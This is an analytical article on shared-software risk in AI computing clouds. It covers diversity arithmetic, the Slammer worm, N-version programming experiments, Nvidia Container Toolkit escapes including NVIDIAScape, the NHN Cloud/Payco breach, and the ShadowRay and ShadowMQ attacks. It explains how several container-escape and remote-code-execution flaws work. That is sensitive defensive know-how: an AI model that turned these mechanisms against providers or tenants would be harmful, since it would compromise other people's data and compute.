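Data centres are much less likely to fail together if they run different software. A company might keep a copy of its AI service at a second provider in case the first one fails. Suppose each provider's software has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw. If the two providers use independent software, the chance that both have a flaw is only 0.25 percent. If they use the same software, that chance is still 5 percent, so the backup gives no protection against this kind of problem.

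But diversity may help an attacker who needs only one victim. A thief who wants GPUs to resell can use any provider with a weakness, and he is much more likely to find one in 20 different products than in one shared product, if he examines all 20. If he has time to study only one, his chance of finding a flaw is 5 percent either way. A spy who wants one particular lab's model also has a 5 percent chance either way, because only the flaws at that lab's provider matter to him.

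The example treats every flaw as a breach, although a provider may patch in time or have a second barrier. It also assumes that a flaw affects everyone who runs the product, whatever their settings, and that all providers are equally large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a flaw at one of them could matter more than a flaw at ten small neoclouds. Finally, the example assumes that independent products have unrelated flaws and that shared products are no safer than separate ones, and both assumptions are doubtful.

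### What an exploit costs per victim

The table also leaves out the attacker's effort. Most of that effort can go into finding a flaw and building a reliable exploit. If this takes effort *D* and each use of the exploit takes *A*, the effort per target for *n* identical targets is *D*/*n* + *A*.

Suppose an exploit costs $200,000 to develop and $500 to use each time. Attacking one target costs $200,500. If 20 targets run the same software, the cost falls to $10,500 per target, and with 200 it falls to $1,500. If an average target is worth $50,000 to the attacker, the exploit loses money with four targets and makes a profit with five. If every target ran different software, the attacker would have to spend $200,000 on a new exploit for each one, and none of the attacks would be worthwhile.

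So unusual software can protect a provider even if it has as many flaws as common software, because attackers have less reason to look for them. This protection weakens as exploits become cheaper to develop. If development cost $20,000, attacking a single provider with unique software would cost $20,500, well below the $50,000 reward. The SemiAnalysis testers built their attack on one provider's Kubernetes cluster in an afternoon. AI models that find and exploit flaws cheaply could therefore remove much of this protection.

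### The monoculture argument

The best-known case against shared software is more than 20 years old. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, wrote about Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94 percent of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002. They compared a world of near-identical computers to a monoculture in farming, where one blight can destroy the whole harvest. Their argument has six main steps:

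1. Society depends on networked computers, and attackers can hijack those computers and use their power.
2. Complex programs contain flaws, and more complex ones contain more.
3. Computers that run the same software have the same flaws, so an attack on one can cascade to the others.
4. Having spare computers of the same kind does not help, because the attack can reach them too.
5. Having different kinds of computer does help, because each attack works on only some of them.
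6. Customers cannot easily diversify by themselves because the dominant product locks them in, so governments should intervene.

They proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50 percent of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

The step about spare computers is sound, as the example of the backup provider shows, but the proposed limit is less convincing. Geer and colleagues wrote that it "would moot monoculture risk", yet a 50 percent limit allows two products to split the market. In the 20-provider example, that split lowers the chance that all the providers fail together to 1 in 400, but nearly doubles the chance that at least half of them do. Four equal products would reduce both risks.

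Lock-in is also a reasonable concern for AI computing. According to Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, a company that builds its products on Nvidia's CUDA ties its code to Nvidia's chips, so switching is difficult even if a rival's chips are cheaper or faster.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had a stake in the argument because it had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. This is a reason to check the argument against evidence from other sources, especially the claims that attacks cascade and that different software fails separately.

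### How fast the Slammer worm grew

Geer and colleagues cited the Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, as an example of a cascade. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The team's announcement to network operators, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (NANOG, 2003), put the number of victims at 75,000 or more.

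Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses. A simple model of this kind of growth is

new infections per second = *s* × *I* × (*V* − *I*) / 2<sup>32</sup>

where *I* is the number of infected machines, *V* is the number of machines with the flaw, and *s* is the number of copies each infected machine sends per second. There are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. While few machines are infected, the growth is exponential, and the doubling time is inversely proportional to *V*.

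If 75,000 machines had the flaw, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds means each infected machine sent about 4,700 copies per second. At that pace, one infection would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The real outbreak took longer because the worm's traffic overloaded parts of the network and more and more copies went to machines that were already infected.

According to the model, if half of those 75,000 machines had run a different database program without the flaw, the doubling time would have been 17 seconds. This diversity would have halved the number of infected machines, but Slammer would still have reached them within minutes, leaving little more time to react.

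Slammer is good evidence that a shared flaw can cause a very fast cascade. It is weaker evidence that market dominance is the problem, because its 75,000 victims occupied fewer than 1 in 50,000 possible addresses. A worm that searches fast enough can spread through a product that few people use. Missing patches also played a large part. Geer and colleagues acknowledge that the patch was already six months old, and machines that had installed it were safe even though they ran the same software.

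A worm like Slammer could not spread through most flaws in GPU drivers or container toolkits, because an attacker must already be running code on the machine to use them. An attacker would more realistically rent from one provider after another and reuse the same exploit. The BMCs and monitoring programs that some operators leave open to the internet are more like Slammer's targets.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

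The figure of 1 in 100 million assumes that the 20 products have unrelated flaws. Engineers once hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Similarly, this method works best if the versions rarely make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the 27 finished programs on a million further tests.

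Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right result more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students tested for an angle of zero degrees but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The specification was clear on this point and the students had not copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong.

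Knight and Leveson themselves pointed out the experiment's limits. It covered one task, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, far shorter than a GPU driver. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later published a reply.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) made the result more convincing by repeating the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the agents the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical error, and some programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same tests. A provider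 that asked an AI agent to rewrite a shared program might therefore reproduce some of the original's mistakes.

Diversity was still useful. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group.

These experiments counted wrong answers to random inputs, not security flaws. If two programs share a fault that one input in 100,000 triggers, an attacker can search for that input rather than choose inputs at random, then send it to both. GPU providers also do not run several drivers and take a vote, so the gain from voting does not directly apply to them.

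Different products can also share a flaw because they follow the same standard. For example, two companies that each wrote their own IPMI firmware from scratch would both have the password weakness in the IPMI standard.

Suppose that, in the 20-provider example, there is a 1 percent chance that all 20 products contain the same error, perhaps from a shared standard. The chance that at least half the providers are affected then rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 100. In practice, diversity probably gives much less protection than it would if errors were independent, though it can still be much better than having everyone use the same code.

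### The case for sharing software

Maintaining several systems well is expensive. Days after the monoculture report appeared, Weimer (2003) objected on the Full Disclosure security mailing list that companies would do better to put enough resources into protecting a uniform environment. He wrote that many companies with uniform systems had ways to counter the recent malware but used none of them, and that diversity adds staffing costs.

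This objection applies strongly to GPU clouds. A provider already must match the firmware of dozens of components in a single rack of 72 GPUs. If it added a second type of accelerator, its staff would have to learn, test and patch another set of drivers, firmware and tools. Many of the weaknesses reported in the SemiAnalysis audit came from outdated software and wrong settings, and a small team with twice as many configurations would probably make more of these mistakes.

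Shared software can also attract more scrutiny, because few outsiders would spend weeks examining a program that only one small provider runs. When Nvidia's researchers found flaws in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware, their work was useful to everyone who used the firmware. The supplier can write one correction for all its customers instead of leaving each to find and fix its own version of the problem, though in practice this can take several steps, as it did with MegaRAC.

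Scrutiny has limits, because attackers also study popular software, and AMI's firmware had two very similar login bypasses within a few years. But suppose scrutiny reduced the chance of a serious flaw in the shared toolkit from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected number of affected providers would fall from 1 to 0.2, so the average provider would face one-fifth the risk. The chance that at least half are affected would be 1 percent, still far higher than with 20 independent products. Sharing can therefore be the better choice for each provider and still leave the industry open to a rare, very large failure.

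Copies of the same program can be arranged differently in each computer's memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed location may fail on the next machine. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code in this way, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Everyone can still use the same patch. Scrambling does not help with mistakes in a program's logic, such as the one behind MegaRAC's login bypass.

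Most providers cannot realistically replace shared software with their own. A small neocloud cannot develop and maintain its own GPU driver, but it can choose which accelerators to buy, whether to put containers inside virtual machines, and which optional features to turn off.

### How uniform is AI computing?

Nvidia is dominant, but estimates of its share depend on what they measure. Koh cites industry estimates of about 80 percent of the market for high-end AI chips in data centres. Other estimates are lower because they cover all AI computing capacity, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share at more than 60 percent, based on estimates from January 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths in November.

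Epoch AI measures capacity by comparing each chip's maximum speed with that of an Nvidia H100. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, though it is most confident in those for Nvidia. The figures cover all the chips that companies have bought, including those they don't rent out.

Google accounts for much of the difference between the two sets of figures. It holds about 25 percent of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that is its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute*. Google's TPUs therefore make up roughly 19 percent of the total, and Nvidia's share of the rest is about 74 percent. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, so a customer comparing GPU clouds will probably find even less variety than Nvidia's worldwide share of 60 percent suggests.

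This may be starting to change. In November 2026, The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that AMD and other smaller rivals were winning customers such as Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centres.

Nvidia's market share is only a rough guide to how many providers a flaw would affect. Two providers with Nvidia GPUs may have different chip generations, driver versions and settings. Whether the Rowhammer attacks succeeded, for example, depended on the model of card and usually on its error-correction setting. NVIDIAScape, a flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit, could affect many providers, but its consequences depended on what else separated their tenants. Running old software can occasionally protect a provider from a newly introduced flaw, but it usually means keeping flaws that others have fixed.

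Chip market share can also make providers look more diverse than they are. A provider that replaces its Nvidia GPUs with AMD's gets a different driver and container toolkit, but it may still use the Linux kernel, Kubernetes and servers with MegaRAC firmware, and its tenants may still install PyTorch. A company that wants a backup provider with different weaknesses therefore has to compare each layer of the two providers' hardware and software.

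## One container flaw at many providers, and a driver breach

Most providers that run containers on Nvidia GPUs use the same program, the Nvidia Container Toolkit, to connect the containers to the GPUs. Between September 2024 and July 2025, Nvidia announced fixes for three serious flaws in the toolkit, each of which could let a malicious container break out onto its host. Security researchers used one toolkit flaw against more than ten providers. Their access to other tenants' resources ranged from none at one provider to complete at another.

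In late 2026, intruders broke into the South Korean provider NHN Cloud through a flaw in Nvidia's GPU driver. Much less is known about how that attack worked, but it harmed millions of people.

### Why the toolkit has full control of the host

When a container starts, the toolkit gives it access to the GPU and to the Nvidia libraries that match the host's driver. Tenants cannot reliably pack these libraries into their images because they do not know which driver version the host will have.

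The toolkit must run outside the container as root, the Linux administrator account with full control of the machine. It does much of its work through hooks, small programs that run at fixed points while a container starts. The Open Container Initiative, an industry body, defines those points in its standard for container software.

Some hooks run after the container's files are in place but before the container is fully isolated from the host. For that moment, a program with full control of the host handles files and settings that a stranger may have written. If the program relies on a malicious one, the stranger can take control of the program.

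### Three flaws in ten months

The first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, arose because the toolkit checked a location among the container's files and used it a moment later. In between, a malicious image could change what that location pointed to, so that the toolkit attached the host's own files to the container. An attacker could then take over the host.

Nvidia's first fix, released in September 2024, was incomplete. Researchers found that a specially made image could still access the host's files in much the same way. Nvidia gave the remaining flaw its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359, and announced a second fix in February 2025. A provider that installed the first patch promptly was still vulnerable for more than four months, and a check for the first CVE alone would have reported its machines as safe.

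The third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, did not depend on timing. The cloud security company Wiz discovered it and named it NVIDIAScape. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's privileged hooks inherited environment variables from the container image. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and some of them determine what code it loads. An attacker could use an image's variables to make the hook load code from the image itself, and that code would run as root on the host.

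Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on May 17, 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on July 15. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0, according to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025). The attack is far simpler than the Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory.

| Flaw | Fix announced | Fixed in version | What the toolkit wrongly trusted |
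|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 1.16.2 | A file location that could change after the check |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 1.17.4 | The same, because the first fix was incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | 1.17.8 | Settings supplied by the container image |

Updating to the newest software could make a provider less safe. In versions before 1.17.5, NVIDIAScape affected the toolkit only in one particular mode. A provider running version 1.17.4 in the other mode had the fixes for the first two flaws and was not yet exposed to the third, but updating to 1.17.5 made it vulnerable. Only version 1.17.4 offered this advantage, and it did so by luck. Providers that stayed on older releases to avoid new mistakes still had at least one of the earlier flaws.

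### One flaw at more than ten providers

Two Wiz researchers described their attacks on GPU clouds at a security conference in the summer of 2025. According to a summary of the talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a single container escape in the Nvidia toolkit let them compromise more than ten cloud providers. They only had to choose the container image that the provider ran. Many GPU services routinely let customers do this, so the researchers did not have to steal a password or find an exposed server first.

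The flaw was almost certainly CVE-2024-0132. In its July 2025 article about NVIDIAScape, Wiz wrote that it had reached customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean a few months earlier through "similar" flaws. CVE-2024-0132 is the only earlier toolkit flaw named in the article.

"Compromise" here means that the researchers escaped their container. What they found outside it varied greatly. The talk covered three services in detail.

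**Azure Container Instances** is a Microsoft service that runs customers' containers without making them rent and manage a server. Microsoft designed it to use a hypervisor to keep each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine. The researchers escaped their container through the toolkit flaw, but the virtual machine they reached held only their own work, so they got no access to other tenants.

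**Replicate** runs AI models that its customers package as containers. The researchers reached some data that did not belong to them, but the exposure was limited, and Replicate detected them. Something other than the container must have limited their access, perhaps a restriction on what the host could reach or staff stepping in before they got further.

**Paperspace** is a GPU cloud owned by DigitalOcean. The researchers compromised the whole service and could access every tenant's models, secrets and source code.

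Escaping a container through the toolkit flaw gives an attacker one server and whatever the tenants on that server have left unprotected. To reach every tenant at Paperspace, the researchers must also have found something on or near the server that gave access to the rest of the service, such as a powerful credential or a shared storage system. Paperspace's own design allowed this wider access.

The comparison is informative because all three services had the same flaw. The summary of Ben-Sasson and Riancho's talk describes it as a zero-day, meaning no patch existed when they used it. If so, faster patching cannot explain why Azure did better. The most likely explanation is that Azure ran each customer's containers inside a virtual machine.

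The comparison shows that the same flaw can have very different consequences, but not how common each outcome is. The researchers chose these three services because they contrast, and the results at the others could be closer to Azure's or to Paperspace's. It is also not a controlled experiment, because the services differed in more than their use of virtual machines. Replicate's monitoring, for example, may have mattered as much as its architecture.

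Wiz sells cloud security products, so it benefits when customers worry about container escapes. Google, which competes with all three services, now owns Wiz. But Microsoft, one of Google's largest rivals, got the best result, so commercial interest does not obviously explain the ranking.

### What the 37 percent estimate measures

Wiz estimated in July 2025 that NVIDIAScape affected 37 percent of cloud environments. A cloud environment here means everything one organisation runs in the cloud. Wiz sells software that scans its customers' environments, so the figure is presumably the share of those environments in which it found at least one vulnerable copy of the toolkit.

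Such a figure is a poor measure of how many machines have the flaw. Suppose 100 companies each run 1,000 servers, and 37 of the companies each have one server with the old toolkit. Then 37 percent of the environments are affected, but only 37 of the 100,000 servers, or 0.037 percent. The figure would also be 37 percent if every server at those 37 companies had the flaw.

Most of these organisations are also tenants, not providers. A company that runs only its own containers on its own virtual machines may have a vulnerable toolkit but no hostile container to exploit it. Wiz advises such companies to prioritise hosts that run untrusted or public images. It adds that a server's exposure to the internet is irrelevant, because the attack arrives inside the image. A firewall would not help a company that downloaded a malicious image from a public collection.

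An attacker can use a vulnerable copy of the toolkit to steal another tenant's data only if they can get an image onto the host, other tenants' data is within reach, and no other barrier stops them. The estimate therefore does not measure how often attacks succeed. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* found no evidence at the time that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

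The 37 percent average could also understate the problem at GPU clouds. Before the patch, nearly all providers that ran tenants' containers on Nvidia GPUs probably had some version of the toolkit, and their business involves running images from strangers. For these providers, the estimate matters less than whether they had installed the fix and what other isolation an attacker would face after escaping the container.

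### The same flaw a year later

In 2026, some providers still had not installed the fix for NVIDIAScape, a flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit. Nanos and colleagues used the flaw in their audit of GPU clouds, nine to twelve months after Nvidia announced it.

The testers built a container image with harmless code inside. If the toolkit's privileged hook loaded it, the code left a marker and recorded which account it was running under. At several providers, the code ran as root outside the container. One of these tests was on a machine with a single H100 that anyone could rent through the provider's website.

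The escape led only into a virtual machine, which is also what protected Azure's other customers. Nanos and colleagues treat this as a good example of layered security, though they did not test how strong the second barrier was.

A provider with a good second barrier can still neglect other shared software. When the testers audited Azure, its Kubernetes service had a recent enough toolkit, but the Nvidia driver there and in a separate Slurm cluster was older than the testers' minimum version. An old version doesn't prove that an attacker could have broken in. But the driver is more privileged than the toolkit, and a few months later intruders broke into a provider through the driver.

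### What NHN Cloud has confirmed

NHN Cloud runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The centre opened in October 2023 and serves about 200 institutions and companies (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*). It has Nvidia H100s and Korean-made AI chips (The Asia Business Daily, *From Securing GPUs to Operations... A Platform for Enhanced Efficiency*), and NHN Cloud added Nvidia's newer B300s in August 2026.

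The company announced the breach on its website on December 6, 2026. 东方财富网's Chinese-language report *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) describes the notice in detail. An outside attacker used a flaw in an Nvidia GPU driver to get into an internal container environment and then compromised the hypervisor layer. The first attempt came early on November 29. Records showed that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses while running on a compromised hypervisor.

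NHN Cloud found malware on some of the hypervisors. It blocked the two outside addresses, cut off the machines the attackers had used as relays, and revoked credentials it believed they had obtained. It also shut down the API of a management tool they had compromised.

The company has not named the flaw or the driver version. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) adds that the company has not explained how the attackers got from the container to the hypervisors, or how many customers' systems they affected. Nothing links the breach to the Container Toolkit.

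Without a CVE, other providers cannot tell whether they have the same flaw. Nvidia had published five high-severity driver flaws on September 30, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), but nobody has established that the attackers used one of them. If they did, NHN Cloud had not installed a two-month-old patch, and providers that had were safe. If they used a flaw Nvidia did not yet know about, every provider with an affected driver may have been vulnerable at the same time.

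### How the attackers may have reached the hypervisors

To use a driver flaw, the attackers probably had to already be running a program on one of NHN Cloud's machines, perhaps as a paying tenant or with a stolen login. The access the flaw gave them depends on where the driver was running.

If the container was in a virtual machine that had a whole GPU to itself, taking over the driver would have given the attackers control of only that virtual machine, and they would have needed another way to reach the hypervisor. If the container ran directly on a physical server, the driver flaw could have given them control of that server. They could then have attacked the company's hypervisors over its internal network.

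A third possibility is that several virtual machines shared a GPU through Nvidia's virtual GPU software. Part of this software, the Virtual GPU Manager, runs on the hypervisor's side of the barrier, and Nvidia has fixed flaws in it. One, CVE-2025-33220, could let a malicious virtual machine compromise the hypervisor, according to eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes another that could let a malicious virtual machine run its own code in the manager. No public evidence connects either flaw to NHN Cloud, but they show that a virtual machine is a weaker barrier when Nvidia's software runs on both sides of it.

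The attackers may also have bypassed the barrier by stealing administrators' credentials. NHN Cloud shut down a compromised management tool and revoked credentials, so the attackers had got into the management plane. A notice from NHN Payco, a payment service affected by the breach, supports this explanation. Payco said the attackers used a software flaw to seize administrator rights and then installed malware in the area that manages the servers, as 이 (2026) reports in *NHN페이코 해킹에 개인정보 570만건 유출…"결제정보는 미포함"(종합)*.

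Given this order of events, the attackers most likely used stolen administrator rights to put the malware on the hypervisors, though they could have gained those rights through a flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager. The breach is therefore good evidence that an attacker can take control of a provider's hypervisors, but much weaker evidence that a tenant can break out of a well-isolated virtual machine.

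### The theft from Payco

When NHN Cloud announced the breach, it said it had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Two days later, Payco disclosed that it had lost the data of about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants.

The theft happened before the first announcement. According to 이, the data left Payco's servers between about 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. on December 5, more than six days after the first attack. NHN Cloud discovered the intrusion that day. 홍 (2026), in *NHN페이코 해킹에 606만명 정보 유출…간편결제 최대 규모*, reports that Payco learned of it at about 4 p.m. on December 6. The company's early statement may have been accurate about what it had confirmed, but it was not evidence that the data was safe.

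The attackers took users' encrypted names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. They also took dates of birth, sex, nationality and an identifier that Korean companies use to recognise the same person across services, none of which was encrypted. For some users, they also took encrypted national registration numbers and copies of identity documents. Payco believes the attackers did not get the encryption keys, login details, passwords or card data.

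If the keys are safe, encryption greatly reduced the harm. But someone who controls a hypervisor can normally read the memory of its virtual machines, and a running payment service has to keep some keys in memory to use its data. Payco's finding therefore depends on how much the attackers controlled and what the logs recorded, and the investigation is continuing.

The attack began in a data centre in Gwangju, but Payco's data was stored elsewhere. NHN Cloud has concluded that the breach spread from Gwangju to its data centre in Pangyo, near Seoul, according to another Korean news report, *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* (차, 2026). The two sites are more than 200 kilometres apart. NHN Cloud has not published how the breach spread between them, but the attackers could plausibly have used a management system or credential that worked at both. On December 7, the company brought the interfaces it had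 shut down back online in all its regions at once.

Payco is also a sister company of NHN Cloud. It may have had closer connections to the provider's internal systems than ordinary customers do, so its loss does not show that other customers' data was stolen too. NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea and government bodies. It had not finished assessing the damage by December 9.

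차 suggests that NHN Cloud let its security spending fall behind. Between 2023 and 2025, its revenue grew by 53 percent, while the share of revenue it spent on information security fell from 4.5 to 3.01 percent. These figures imply that the amount it spent stayed about the same, at roughly 6.4 to 6.5 billion won a year. Its security staff shrank slightly, from 38.8 to 37.8 full-time positions, while its competitors Naver Cloud and KT Cloud added security staff. Both competitors still spent a smaller share of their revenue on security than NHN Cloud did. NHN Cloud's security budget did not grow with its business, but this is weak evidence about the cause of the breach.

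### When a second barrier helps

A second barrier held at Azure because the toolkit flaw gave the researchers nothing they could use against it. They had root only in their own virtual machine, which many tenants have as part of an ordinary rental.

NHN Cloud also used hypervisors to separate its customers. If the attackers reached those hypervisors with stolen administrator rights, one set of credentials could open both of the company's barriers. Likewise, the distance between its two data centres would not stop anyone who could log in to both.

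A customer therefore needs to know not only whether a provider puts containers inside virtual machines, but also what an attacker could find on the machine outside the container, and whether any of it gives access to the hypervisors, the storage or another site. At Paperspace, what could be found there gave access to every tenant's data without a second flaw in Nvidia's software.

Each provider decides which keys it leaves on a GPU server, even though it has little control over when the next flaw in the toolkit or driver appears.

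## Flaws in the AI frameworks tenants install

Attackers can use a provider's accelerators even if the provider patches its drivers promptly and puts every container inside a virtual machine, because tenants install their own software. Much of that software accepts work over a network. If a tenant leaves such a program open to the internet, an attacker can use the tenant's accelerators without breaking into any of the provider's systems.

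### Programs that accept work from a network

A large AI job needs a program to divide it among many machines. A common choice is Ray, an open-source framework maintained by the company Anyscale. Users send jobs to a Ray cluster through a programming interface called the Jobs API. A job can be any program, including a single operating system command.

Inference servers such as vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's Triton load a trained model onto accelerators and answer requests that arrive over the network. Some also send messages between their own parts over the network, for example when a model is split across several machines. Outsiders should never be able to reach these internal connections.

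An attacker who can make one of these programs run malicious code gains access to everything the tenant's job can use, without having to escape the container.

Ray's Jobs API did not check who was sending a job. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* explains that anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard over the network could run programs on the cluster. Researchers reported this flaw, CVE-2023-48022, and four others in late 2023. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one.

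Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company left a login out of Ray. Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run code that arrives over a network, so its users have to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. It feared that users would rely on a login and neglect their network defences. It acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login.

Adding authentication to Ray took about two years. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, which still marks the flaw as disputed, notes that users of version 2.52.0 and later can turn authentication on, but it was off by default. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck assigned that default its own CVE, which was later rejected as incompatible with Ray's stated security model, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). Anyscale plans to turn authentication on by default in a future release.

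Many security scanners skip disputed CVEs, so a tenant with an exposed Ray cluster could get a clean report.

### What attackers did with exposed Ray clusters

Oligo, a company that sells software for detecting such attacks, described the first ShadowRay campaign in March 2024. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which contained cryptocurrency miners or hidden connections that let the attackers run commands. The oldest trace of the campaign dated from September 5, 2023, nearly three months before Anyscale's statement.

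The clusters also exposed database passwords, SSH keys, and credentials for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. With some of the Hugging Face credentials, an attacker could have replaced published models and compromised anyone who downloaded them. Oligo saw evidence that the attackers had copied password files, but for many of the other credentials it showed only that the attackers could have copied them.

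Different criminals ran the second campaign, which *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported on November 18. Their mining software shut down rival miners and used only about 60 percent of a machine's capacity to avoid attention. On clusters with Nvidia A100s, they hid the mining from Ray's dashboard, which showed the GPUs as idle. The attackers also stole database credentials and used captured machines to flood other websites with traffic. One server gave them access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets.

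The largest cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe had more than 1,000 machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. For 1,000 machines, that is about 35 cents an hour each, far too little for a server with a modern data-centre GPU. So the cluster probably consisted mainly of ordinary processors, which can also mine some cryptocurrencies.

Estimates of how many Ray systems were exposed vary widely. Oligo wrote of thousands of servers in March 2024, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts on March 28 of that year. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number above 230,000, based on the search engine Shodan. They acknowledge that some of these were decoys and that they had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. They also describe the growth as tenfold, which does not fit a rise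 from a few thousand to more than 200,000. The 230,000 figure is best read as a count of systems that looked like Ray, whether or not attackers could take them over.

Other criminals soon adopted the method. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, reports that the security company TXOne detected a few attempts to exploit the flaw in the spring of 2024, then 803 in the last quarter of 2025. Some came from the operators of established botnets (networks of hijacked machines). The figures cover only attempts detected by TXOne's sensors, and Toyama does not say how many succeeded elsewhere.

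### Did the second campaign spread by itself?

The sequence Lumelsky and Elbaz describe for ShadowRay 2.0 includes a step that a true worm would not need. They still call ShadowRay 2.0 a self-propagating worm, and Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* describes it in similar terms.

A captured cluster searched the internet for other exposed Ray clusters and sent each one a small test job. If the job ran, the new machine contacted an address that the attackers monitored. The attackers then sent that machine the full malware, and it began searching too. Each new infection therefore depended on the attackers, whereas Slammer sent a complete copy of itself to every address it tried.

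Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect that the attackers automated their side of the campaign, because the group replaced a banned GitHub account within two hours. The public evidence supports a partly automated campaign that reused one exploit, but it does not establish that the group used a worm, which would infect machines without anyone directing it.

Infected machines checked a page on the code-sharing site GitLab every 15 minutes for new versions of the malware, which gave defenders something to shut down. After GitLab removed the page on November 5, 2025, the attackers had to replace it, and they had a new one on GitHub by November 10.

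Within a single cluster, the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run the malware on every machine, so the malware did not have to search for targets. A tenant could therefore lose the entire cluster through one open dashboard.

### How copied code carried a flaw between products

A tenant who avoids Ray may still run an inference server with a similar weakness. In *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, Oligo Security found the same unsafe way of receiving data in several competing products.

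The products used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and pickle, Python's built-in method of turning objects into data and back. Pickled data includes instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them as it loads the data, so someone who can send a pickled message to a program that loads it can make that program run code of their choice. These servers accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them.

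| Product | Evidence about where the code came from | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Oligo found the pattern here first | Replaced pickle in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Source of the code in SGLang | Made a safer engine the default in May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Nearly identical pattern, but no specific source named | Added a check on messages in May 2025 |
| SGLang | File begins with "Adapted from vLLM" | Incomplete fixes |
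| Modular's Max Server | Borrowed from vLLM and SGLang | Replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | Same pattern, but no specific source named | Still vulnerable |

The copying from vLLM to SGLang, and from both to Max Server, is well documented. Published evidence shows the same mistake in Meta's and Nvidia's products, but not a copied file. Separate teams could easily have made the mistake independently, as Knight and Leveson's students did with the same geometrical error, because ZeroMQ's Python library includes a ready-made function that receives a message and unpickles it.

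A company that ran vLLM at one provider and kept a backup on SGLang at another could have had the same weakness in both. An attacker might have had to adapt the message to each product, but would already have understood the flaw.

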